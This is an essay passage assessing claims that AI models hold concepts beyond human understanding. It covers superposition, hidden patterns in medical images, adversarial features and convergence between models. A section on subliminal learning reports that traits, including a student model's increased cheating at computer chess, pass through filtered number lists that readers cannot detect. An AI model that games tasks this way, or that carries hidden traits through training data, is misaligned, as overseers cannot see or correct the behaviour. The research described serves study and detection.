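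Wheatley supposes that a language model has one dimension for gender, another for weight and another for redness. Elhage and colleagues explain why the coordinates of a word embedding need not mean anything. Engineers could apply a reversible transformation to every embedding and undo it in the weights that follow. All the coordinates would change, but the model would behave exactly as before.

There are also far more available directions than coordinates. *LLMs and Beyond* puts the number at more than 10²⁰ in a space of 4,096 dimensions, if no two directions may have a cosine similarity above 0.15. (The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) So the width of a layer sets no useful limit on how many concepts a model can hold, and we cannot infer from it whether people could understand any of them.

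The analogy also uses "dimension" in different senses for people and machines. The three dimensions for people are those of the space we live in and can picture, whereas the thousands for a machine are numbers describing its internal state. In that second sense, a human brain has about 86 billion dimensions, one for each neuron. Brains may also store information somewhat as networks do. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes a paper that found signs of features with overlapping directions in the visual cortex, though the paper had not passed peer review when the essay appeared. Wheatley's example of the dog involves only a missing sensor, like people's inability to see infrared light.

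The analogy also oversimplifies how machines' abilities compare with ours. A four-dimensional space contains whole three-dimensional spaces, so a being at home there would miss nothing that we can see. Machines have the uneven abilities that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, so they can miss things that people see.

The tesseract is a poor example of something beyond human comprehension. Strange Horizons notes that four coordinates work very well for computation, even if they are little help in visualising the shape. A tesseract is made by stretching a cube in a new direction. The cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. Stretching leaves one copy at the start and another at the end, which makes 16 corners. Each copy has 12 edges, and each original corner traces out one more, so there are 2×12 + 8 = 32 edges. The same reasoning gives 2×6 + 12 = 24 faces and 2×1 + 6 = 8 cubes. By Pythagoras's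 theorem, the longest diagonal of a tesseract with sides of length 1 is √4, or 2. Mathematicians can do the same calculations for a hundred dimensions without picturing anything.

A defender of the analogy could reply that the tesseract is easy to understand only because its rule is so short. That is fair, and a network may well contain something with no short rule. But the difficulty would then come from the length of the rule, not the number of dimensions. The argument from scale left open whether people can understand such rules, and the shadow analogy does not help settle that.

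Explanations in words also differ from shadows because a listener can ask questions about them. Van Treuren could have asked GPT-4 what a person who accepted the Recursive Purpose Matrix would do differently, or for a case that it excludes. Each question can give another view of the idea, as moving the lamp gives another shadow of the same object. The answers may be wrong, and a model may describe its own workings badly, but a listener can test many of the answers.

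Putting reasoning into words can make it less efficient and less accurate. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports on Coconut, a language model whose intermediate steps stay as lists of numbers instead of becoming words. Its developers compared it with a version of GPT-2 that they had trained to write out its reasoning. On one logic test both were 98.8% accurate, but Coconut used about a tenth as many tokens. On another, which involved choosing from a large set of options, Coconut scored 97% with about a third as many tokens, while the GPT-2 version scored 77.5%. These results suggest that words limit some kinds of reasoning, but people can solve logic puzzles of this kind themselves, so the results aren't evidence that the reasoning was beyond them.

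### Plots and short explanations that mislead

The analogy is still useful as a practical warning about summaries. Wheatley gives the example of Google's Street View, which sometimes confuses the road on a bridge with the road beneath it because the two have the same latitude and longitude. The map works almost everywhere but fails where height, the missing dimension, matters. A two-dimensional plot of a network's activations can fail in the same way, by showing two states that lead to different behaviour at the same point.

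Short explanations carry a similar risk. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and the explanation is that the applicant's income was too low. The model might refuse everybody below that income, or it might apply the limit only in certain postcodes. The explanation is true in both cases, and its wording gives no hint that anything is missing. A clerk could tell the two rules apart by entering the same applicant again with a different postcode. People can reduce this ordinary kind of ignorance if they realise that the explanation was only one view and try others.

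### A network as the shadow of a larger one

Interpretability researchers apply the mathematics of projection more exactly, treating the network itself as the shadow. Elhage and colleagues asked why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Their hypothesis, superposition, is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The real network then behaves like a noisy projection of an imaginary larger one, in which each feature has its own neuron and most neurons are inactive at any moment.

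They tested whether this can happen by training very small networks on invented data. Each input x is a list of features, and each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a table of weights, W, to squeeze it into fewer dimensions. Then it tries to restore the original list with

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b lists one adjustment per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training changes W and b to bring x′ closer to x, with larger penalties for errors on the more important features.

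With five features and two dimensions, how many features the network stored, and how it arranged them, depended on how often they were active. When they were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the two in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

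This example gives each of the pentagon's five features a direction of length 1, with 72° between neighbours, and leaves out the adjustments b for now. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the two activations are (1, 0). The network reads off each feature by computing how far this point extends in that feature's direction, which is the cosine of the angle between them. Feature 1 gets 1. Its two neighbours get cos 72° = 0.31 although they are inactive, and the two features on the far side get cos 144° = −0.81. ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the output is (1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31).

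The false readings of 0.31 are called interference. Negative adjustments can remove them if the network also lengthens the directions to compensate. For example, directions of length 1.20 with b = −0.45 for every feature restore (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). But weaker signals then come out too low, so a feature with a strength of 0.5 reads as only 0.28. Training therefore has to balance reducing interference against preserving weak signals. ReLU is essential because in a purely linear network the interference from overlapping directions always outweighs the benefit of representing more features.

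The problem is worse when two features are active. Suppose features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, using the original directions of length 1. Their directions are 144° apart, and their sum has length 0.62 and points exactly along feature 2, which lies between them. The output is (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0), so the largest value is for feature 2, which is inactive in the input. An input with only feature 2 active, at strength 0.62, would produce the same pair of activations, just as a disk and a sphere can cast the same shadow.

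This seldom matters if the features are rarely active. When each of the five is active 10% of the time, two or more are active together in about 8% of inputs. When each is active half the time, that rises to 81%, and the pentagon would be useless. Elhage's team also found that features tend to be arranged in ways that limit interference. Features that tend to occur together usually end up at right angles, where they don't interfere, while features that never occur together often point in opposite directions.

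They also measured the share of a dimension that each feature receives. To calculate a feature's share, they divided the squared length of its direction by the sum of every feature's squared overlap with that direction, including its own. In the pentagon, a feature's overlap is 1 with itself, 0.31 with two of the others and −0.81 with the remaining two. The squares add up to 2.5, so each feature gets 1/2.5 = 2/5 of a dimension, and the five together use exactly two dimensions. In larger networks with 400 possible features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at the values for particular shapes, such as triangles, tetrahedra and opposite pairs.

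This use of projection nearly reverses the popular analogy, in which the object with more dimensions is incomprehensible and we can grasp only its shadow. In superposition, the larger network would be easier to understand because each of its neurons would stand for one feature, and the projection makes the real network confusing. The original may also be recoverable. A projection normally destroys information, but if nearly all the entries of the original are zero, compressed sensing can often reconstruct it. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do something similar with real models.

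It is uncertain how closely real models resemble the small ones. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what would generalise, and suspected that some of the neat shapes were specific to their set-up. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, add that the first experiments covered only unlimited data. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) says it is unclear how far later successes in extracting readable features from language models support the hypothesis.

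The small networks remain useful for testing methods because the right answer is known in advance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses one to check whether its method can pick out the weights that belong to each feature. But the right answer is known only because the researchers invented the features, which are numbers without any meaning. The experiments therefore do not show whether people could understand every feature of the larger network behind a real model, even if someone recovered them all.

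## Which patterns have machines already found that people had missed?

With real data, researchers have no list of invented features to check against. They usually start with an accuracy figure and then have to find out what produced it. Researchers have now spent several years doing this for four well-known results, and their work has changed what those results are evidence for.

### Sex from a photograph of the retina

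Eye doctors cannot normally tell whether a patient is a man or a woman from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) showed that neural networks can. The team, mostly at Google, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank, a British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service.

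The networks scored an AUC of 0.97 for sex in both groups, which means that a randomly chosen man got a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman 97% of the time. The share of individual patients classified correctly is lower, roughly 91% if the scores for each sex follow bell curves of equal width. In the UK Biobank group, the networks' age estimates were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years for guessing the average age for everyone.

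Poplin and colleagues mapped the regions of the photograph that mattered most to the predictions. Ophthalmologists examined 100 images for each type of prediction without knowing what the model was predicting. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from separate, smaller networks, so they are only indirect evidence about the networks that scored 0.97. They also don't show which features of the highlighted regions a network used.

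*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a model that clinicians built without writing code. It correctly predicted sex in 86.5% of UK Biobank photographs and 78.6% of 252 photographs from a specialist eye clinic. At the clinic, its accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes but only 69.4% for eyes with disease of the fovea, the small central area that gives the sharpest vision. The fovea may therefore matter too, although diseased eyes could have confused the model in other ways. A review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, describes another model, by Munk and colleagues, for which the optic disc was informative.

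In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used such maps to form testable hypotheses. They trained their own network, studied visualisations of its decisions and wrote down what seemed to differ between men's and women's eyes. *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries* (2023) reports that this gave 14 hypotheses about the blood vessels and the optic disc. Nine held up on a second set of photographs, and five of those nine also held up on a third. For example, men's eyes had longer and more branched vessels and a darker area around the optic disc.

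Bownds (2023), in *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers for patient sex*, highlighted the final step, in which the team taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 people with no expertise. Afterwards they improved, with an effect size (d) of 2.63. The effect size compares the gain with the spread in people's scores, so the improvement was large and consistent, but this figure doesn't measure how close they came to matching the network.

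People could therefore have seen at least part of this pattern but had overlooked it. It is harder to say how much remains unexplained. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* reports that a formula based on properties people can measure in the photographs identified sex correctly in 80.4% of cases. It compares this with 97% for AI, but that figure appears to be Poplin's AUC, which is not the percentage of patients classified correctly. A fairer comparison is with the code-free model's 86.5% or the estimated 91% for Poplin's networks. The comparison is rough because the patients came from different countries, but the measurable properties seem to account for most of the improvement over guessing. The rest may come from further signs that nobody has named, or from a combination of cues too weak to notice individually.

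### Race from X-rays

Poplin's networks could also infer a patient's ethnicity from the retina, in moderate to good agreement with the records. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) found that models could infer race from X-rays and other scans, in which radiologists see no sign of it. In the 2022 journal version, usually cited as Gichoya et al., the AUC for recorded race was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

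The team looked for an ordinary explanation and did not find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, while breast density and the diseases visible in the images each predicted it with an AUC of 0.61. No single part of the body accounted for the predictions. The researchers also filtered the images to remove either the coarse shapes or the fine detail. Some filtered images no longer looked like X-rays to a radiologist, but networks could still predict race from them.

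Weak proxies are harder to rule out than these figures suggest, because they add up, like the spam filter's cues. Suppose a hospital uses a certain type of X-ray machine for 60% of patients in one group and 40% in another. Predicting a patient's group from the machine alone gives an AUC of 0.60, about the same as using breast density. With 22 independent differences of that size, predicting the group by counting how many point to each one gives an AUC of about 0.91. Researchers can test the proxies they have records for, but a network may pick up traces of many that nobody recorded.

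Later work found that some of the signal comes from how hospitals take and process the images. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, William Lotter (2024) studied two widely used collections of X-rays and found that technical settings influenced the networks' predictions of race, partly because the settings differed between groups of patients in the original data. When he corrected for these differences without using anyone's race, the gap between groups in how often a diagnostic model missed disease narrowed.

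Part of the pattern is therefore an artefact, reflecting real differences between hospitals and machines rather than between patients' bodies. Lotter thinks many factors probably contribute, and there is still no full list of them. The filtered images suggest that people miss the pattern because it is both faint and spread over the whole image. Nothing in the results suggests that an explanation would be impossible to understand, though it might be a long list of small differences between patients, machines and hospitals.

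### Training images with the wrong labels

Ordinary photographs also contain patterns of this kind. Researchers call a picture an adversarial example if it has been altered in a way that people cannot detect but that makes a network misclassify it. Many researchers regarded this effect as a malfunction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the changes often alter patterns that do help to classify pictures, which it calls non-robust features.

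They define a feature f as a rule that assigns a number to every picture x. When there are two categories, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even after someone changes each picture in the most damaging way within a small limit. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

A made-up example shows how a feature can be accurate but almost invisible. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, consists of 3,072 brightness values, which we can put on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that cat pictures differ from the average by 0.01 at every value, up at some and down at others in a fixed arrangement, and that dog pictures differ by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Random variation of about 0.25 hides this at any one value. But averaging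 all 3,072, with the signs lined up, reduces the random variation to 0.25/√3072, or 0.0045, and the result identifies the animal about 98.7% of the time. Shifting every value by 0.02, about five steps on the 256-step scale that screens use, turns the cat signal into a dog signal. The picture still looks like a cat. (Nearby values in real pictures vary together, so a real feature of this kind would be less reliable.)

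To show that real networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on normal pictures.
2. For each picture, they chose a target category, such as "frog" for a picture of a dog.
3. They changed the picture very slightly until the classifier answered "frog".
4. They saved the altered picture, which still looks like a dog, under the label "frog".
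5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

In one version, the researchers chose the target labels at random, so the visible animal carried no information about the label. A person could have learned nothing from this set, but a network trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 test pictures. Guessing would get 10% right, and an ordinary network gets about 95%.

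The other version was a harder test, because every dog was relabelled "frog" and each other category also got one fixed new label. A network that learned the visible shapes would call normal dogs frogs and get nearly everything wrong. The new network still scored 43.7%, so the faint features must often have outweighed the visible ones. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes the converse experiment, in which Ilyas's team removed non-robust features from the training pictures and the networks became harder to fool but less accurate on natural images.

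Several replies narrowed the claim without overturning the experiment. Preetum Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed image changes that fool one network but not others, and that teach a new network nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise separates changes that use features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that interference between overlapping features may be a major cause. If so, a change could raise a network's score for "frog" through many small overlaps, without adding anything frog-like to the picture. That would explain why networks are easy to fool, but some of the changes must still carry information about real frogs, or training on the relabelled pictures could not have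 produced a working classifier.

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as brittle and "(thus) incomprehensible to humans", but a brittle feature isn't necessarily incomprehensible. The made-up cat feature is as brittle as any, yet anyone can understand an average of small brightness differences. People may also do better than the abstract implies. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. They scored well above chance on most of the images, though many had visible patterns and the participants chose from a short list of labels.

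The result is best read as evidence of patterns made up of many weak parts, each too faint for people to see, that networks add together. Researchers have also made less progress here than with the other results in naming what the networks found. Delavari's team could name features such as longer vessels, but nobody has a similar list for the faint patterns that networks classify as "frog".

### A fondness for cats, passed on in numbers

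The fourth case involves text instead of pictures. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model could pass a trait to another through data with no apparent connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example. The teacher then continues lists of random-looking numbers, and a filter discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers. The researchers train a student model, which has never seen the instruction, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "cat".

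In the original experiments this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, recall that a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, a Chinese company's model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason, which goes roughly as follows. Suppose the student's weights are θ and the teacher's are θ + Δ, where Δ is small. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, we take its product with Δ:

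Δ·JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so training the student to copy the teacher's numbers never moves it away from the teacher. It usually moves the student closer in every respect, including its animal preferences. If the student starts from unrelated weights, its table J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

The argument applies to a teacher whose weights somebody has changed. A teacher that only has an instruction in its prompt has the same weights as the student, so something else must link the two. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a plausible link. The instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations, and training on the teacher's output installs a similar vector in the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was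 writing, the student picked up almost none of the preference, even though the instruction was still in the prompt. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of its new preference. The vectors are specific to a model, so numbers that carry a trace of one model's vector have little effect on another model.

Researchers then disagreed about whether the effect was general. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and learning a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of medium size ("rank") and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording of the prompt. One student model answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time with the default prompt used in its training but only 12.9%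 of the time without that prompt, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

Feng and colleagues showed that the link to LoRA depended largely on training settings. Nief's team had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. When each rank had a suitable rate, the smallest additions transferred the preference best. After training on 25,800 number lists, a student with a rank-1 addition named "cat" 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so only 3% of the time. But with 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly.

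Transfer can also occur without a shared starting model, but it is far weaker. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small language models from the Pythia family. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a control group, and the typical gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% of students passed that test, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. This weaker transfer was still statistically clear.

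Tang and colleagues also made progress on how the numbers carry the preference. They measured how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then replaced every number with a random draw, using only these frequencies. In the Pythia models, the scrambled lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo, another family of models, they passed on only 5% to 36%, so more of the signal there must lie in the order of the numbers.

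A person with a spreadsheet could detect those frequencies, though not by reading a few lists. It is harder to know that they stand for cats, because that connection exists only in the model's weights. Someone with access to the weights can find it, as Blank's team did with the steering vector. The pattern consists of many weak cues and works like a cipher whose key is the model. It is almost the opposite of an alien concept, because a fondness for cats is familiar and only the way it is encoded is unreadable.

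In a related effect called phantom transfer, the teacher writes ordinary answers instead of numbers, and a preference can pass even between different model families. But people and language models can often find subtle traces of the preference by reading those answers, Feng and colleagues note, so at least part of the pattern is visible to people.

Dubiński and colleagues, three of whom worked on the original study, found that more than a harmless preference for an animal can pass this way. They trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another student, trained only on number lists, answered in French 23.5% of the time when a prompt contained a woman's name and never when it contained a man's. A third tried to cheat in 58.3% of its computer chess games, up from 10.9%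 before training. Anyone who checks machine-written training data only by reading it could miss all of these changes.

### Telling a discovery from an artefact

Networks have found patterns that people had missed in eye photographs, X-rays, snapshots and lists of numbers, so such patterns are evidently common. Researchers could not tell from the accuracy figures what kind of pattern each network had found. A network that predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 relied at least partly on blood vessel features that doctors could learn to recognise, while networks with similar scores for race relied partly on differences in hospital equipment. Researchers could distinguish these cases only by naming a suspected cause and testing it on new data, or by changing that cause and checking how the predictions responded.

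Such tests have explained some of the signal in three of the cases, but much less of it in the fourth, the faint image features. None of the four has produced a concept shown to be beyond human understanding. The unexplained parts could in principle contain one, but nobody has ruled out the more ordinary explanations.

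## Do AI concepts move closer to human ones as models grow?

Many researchers expect models to move closer to human ways of thinking as they grow, whereas the argument from scale depends on them moving further away. These researchers think small models have muddled concepts because they lack the data or the capacity for better ones, and that as models improve, their concepts come to match distinctions people already draw. Most of the evidence for this comes from comparing models with one another. Comparisons with people are rarer and less favorable to this view.

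### Why a machine might share human concepts

The simplest reason is that people supply the training data. To predict which remarks the characters in a novel will find rude, a language model has to track roughly what people count as rude. Gyges points out that people create text, whereas cameras only record, so text already picks out what people find worth mentioning. Developers also train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, which rewards the distinctions that raters care about. In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo partly accepts the stronger view that learning a language simply means learning the concepts it expresses.

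A model can still learn other concepts. Training rewards learning any regularity that improves prediction, and raters judge a model's answers rather than the internal states behind them.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, holds that the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others, so many kinds of mind will arrive at the same ones. This would apply even to a machine that had never seen human text. For example, a room contains an enormous number of air molecules, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict nearly everything the air will do to someone standing in it. Any mind that needs to predict the air without tracking every molecule has a reason to use those two quantities. The hypothesis extends this reasoning to trees, cars and people. Its weak point is that the best summary depends on what a mind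 can sense and what it wants to predict, so a being that could follow single molecules might have little use for temperature.

### How to compare two models

Researchers compare two models by checking whether items with similar activations in one also have similar activations in the other. They can't compare the activations number by number, because the coordinates are arbitrary and the models' layers may differ in size.

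*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses a measure called mutual nearest neighbours to compare models. Suppose an image model places a photograph of a beagle closest to photographs of a terrier, a wolf and a fox. A language model that reads only the captions places the beagle's caption closest to those of the terrier, the wolf and a dog lead. Two of the three neighbours match, so the beagle's score is 2/3. The overall score is the average over all items, and it reaches 1 only if every item has the same neighbours in both models.

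Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with one another. Models that did well on a range of visual tasks had similar representations, while those of weak models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it placed close together belonged to images that the vision models also placed close together. This held even for vision models trained without any text.

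"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" draws on results like these to propose that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons. The more tasks a model must handle, the fewer representations work for all of them, so general models have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

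They also prove convergence for an idealised world. In it, every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, and the models learn which observations tend to occur close together in time. For two observations a and b, the best such model gives a similarity of

ln [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If a and b occur together four times as often as they would by chance, for instance, this comes to ln 4, or 1.39. Pictures and descriptions match one to one, so they occur together equally often, and an image model and a language model end up with the same table of similarities.

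The one-to-one rule does not hold in the real world. Huh and colleagues ask how words could convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their highest score for agreement between language and vision was only 0.16, meaning that on average 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours matched. With 1,024 items, chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but most of the neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the mismatch is noise or a major difference.

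Huh's team does compare models with people in one example, which concerns colour. Language models trained only on text arrange colours much as human vision does, and earlier research had found that the resemblance was closer in larger models. The team got roughly the same arrangement from how often colours appear together in photographs.

### What remains after recalibration

The scores can mislead. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some common measures rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. They paid particular attention to centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the models' whole tables of similarities rather than just the nearest neighbours.

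Suppose two models produce only independent random numbers, d of them for each of n items. When d is much larger than n, any two different items are nearly perpendicular in both models. Each item is then similar only to itself in both tables, so the tables match. The CKA score is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.16 for two models with layers of 192 numbers and 0.89 for two with layers of 8,192, roughly the range of layer sizes in the study. Real activations are less spread out than random numbers, so the inflation is smaller, but it is still greater for large models.

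The number of layers also affects the score. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A deeper model provides more pairs of layers to compare, so its best score tends to be higher.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture was compared with the wrong one. They repeated the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and did this many times to find a threshold t that chance alone rarely exceeds. A raw score s then becomes

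(s − t)/(1 − t)

or zero if s is below t. Suppose a large model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a small one scores 0.35 with a threshold of 0.20. The corrected scores are 0.17 and 0.19, so the small model now comes out slightly ahead.

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall shape, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. More capable models thus increasingly matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, and say that it refines the Platonic one rather than refuting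 it.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that vision and language models agree closely even on which items are nearest neighbours. Among 1,024 pictures there may be only one other car, so any two models will pick it as the nearest neighbour of a car. Among millions, the vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on collections of millions. Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable only if the number of neighbours compared grew with the collection, to 1% of the items. The two kinds of model therefore agree on broad categories but arrange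 the details differently.

Koepke and colleagues also extended the original comparison to 55 language models. When they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement with vision models rose with ability at first but levelled off among the newer models. The upward trend partly continued when they used two older language tests. Longer captions increased agreement, as Huh's team had found, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

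In the newest analysis, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the correction for the best layer can itself remove a trend. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA score into −0.85. They could predict such a drop from each model's own features, without knowing how well the models agreed. When they compared fixed layers instead, the upward trend survived the correction. They conclude that overall convergence remains an open question. They also attribute the collapse that Koepke's team reported at least partly to ten neighbours covering shorter distances in a larger collection. Koepke's team likewise say their test becomes more fine-grained as the collection grows, but the difference between mixed and same-type pairs still needs an explanation.

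### Two models can agree on something that people lack

Even if models converged completely with one another, their concepts might not be human ones. Pierucci and colleagues treat agreement between models and agreement with people as separate questions, because two models could settle on the same distinction when people have no concept for it. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues with relabelled pictures comes close to an example. Two networks relied on the same faint patterns, which people cannot see but might still be able to understand.

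The natural abstraction hypothesis would close this gap if the summaries that suit machines also suit people. Agreement between today's models is weak evidence for that, because nearly all of them are neural networks running on similar hardware, and Huh and colleagues note that developers often aim for human-like systems. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the measured agreement may come from spurious correlations. Shuffling the captions can rule out chance matches, but it can't rule out shared human habits, such as photographing and describing the same few features of a landmark. Gyges thinks shared bias is unlikely to explain all the agreement, since image models trained without captions still line up with language models. But those models could still share a human bias, because people chose both what to photograph and what to write about.

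*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the "reality" in the Platonic hypothesis is not the kind of thing a representation can converge to. The idealised proof avoids this problem by naming a definite target, the table of how often observations occur together. But that table could include regularities that people have no concept for.

### More accurate networks that look less like people

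Testing whether models are approaching human concepts requires comparing them with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives from the Platonic hypothesis the prediction that, if brains share the common representation, larger and better models should match brain activity more closely. For several years, vision research seemed to support this, because networks that recognised objects more accurately also better predicted the activity of neurons in the visual cortex.

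The trend then reversed for the most accurate networks. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks with human data on which parts of a picture matter. The human data came from online games in which players marked the parts they thought would identify an object. For the networks, the researchers mapped how strongly each pixel affected the answer. They then correlated the human and machine maps and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the human players.

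On this scale, the network DenseNet121 matched people most closely, at 38%, which corresponds to a plain correlation of about 0.25. ConvNext, the most accurate network, classified 85.8% of test pictures correctly, but its match to people was only 22%, the same as that of BagNet33, which classified 63% correctly. About half of the networks did no better than a single average of all the human maps, which mostly highlights the centre of the picture.

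These maps are a crude guide to what a network uses, so the team also asked 199 people to tell animals from other objects when only some of the important parts were visible. The team found the same trade-off between a network's accuracy and its resemblance to people.

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that more accurate networks were also worse overall at predicting brain activity. They tested 135 networks on 95 neurons in the visual cortex of two monkeys. A small ConvNext network with an accuracy of 74.3% predicted the neurons' activity as well as a much larger network that scored 84.9%. Three public sets of recordings showed the same pattern. The 95 neurons came from areas that respond to faces, and each monkey saw only 14 pictures, so the result may not hold for vision in general. *Better artificial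 intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) cites the study and makes the broader claim in its title.

Networks can become more accurate without this drift. Fel's team trained some networks with an extra penalty whenever their maps differed from the human ones, using maps for nearly 200,000 pictures. These networks became both more like people and more accurate than the same designs trained only to classify. Linsley and colleagues then found that six networks trained in this way predicted the monkeys' neurons better than any of the others. A fairly small amount of human data thus made the networks more human-like, which greater scale alone had not done. Some comparisons also favour newer networks without this extra training. For example, Fel and colleagues mention evidence that networks are becoming better models of how people recognise objects hidden by noise.

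In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), Freiesleben and König argue that there was never a general reason to expect networks to learn human concepts. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate, which an image classifier doesn't have to do. A classifier with a single task can also use shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. Removing a neuron that responds to wings often has little effect on how well a network recognises birds, so the neuron may not stand for wings in any useful sense.

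The point about shortcuts fits the vision results well, because Linsley's team found that a highly accurate network relied strongly on the background, while the monkeys' neurons did not. The experiments with single neurons are weaker evidence, because a network can represent a concept as a direction across many neurons. The point about communication matters less for language models, which learn largely by predicting what people wrote to one another.

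### The Olah curve

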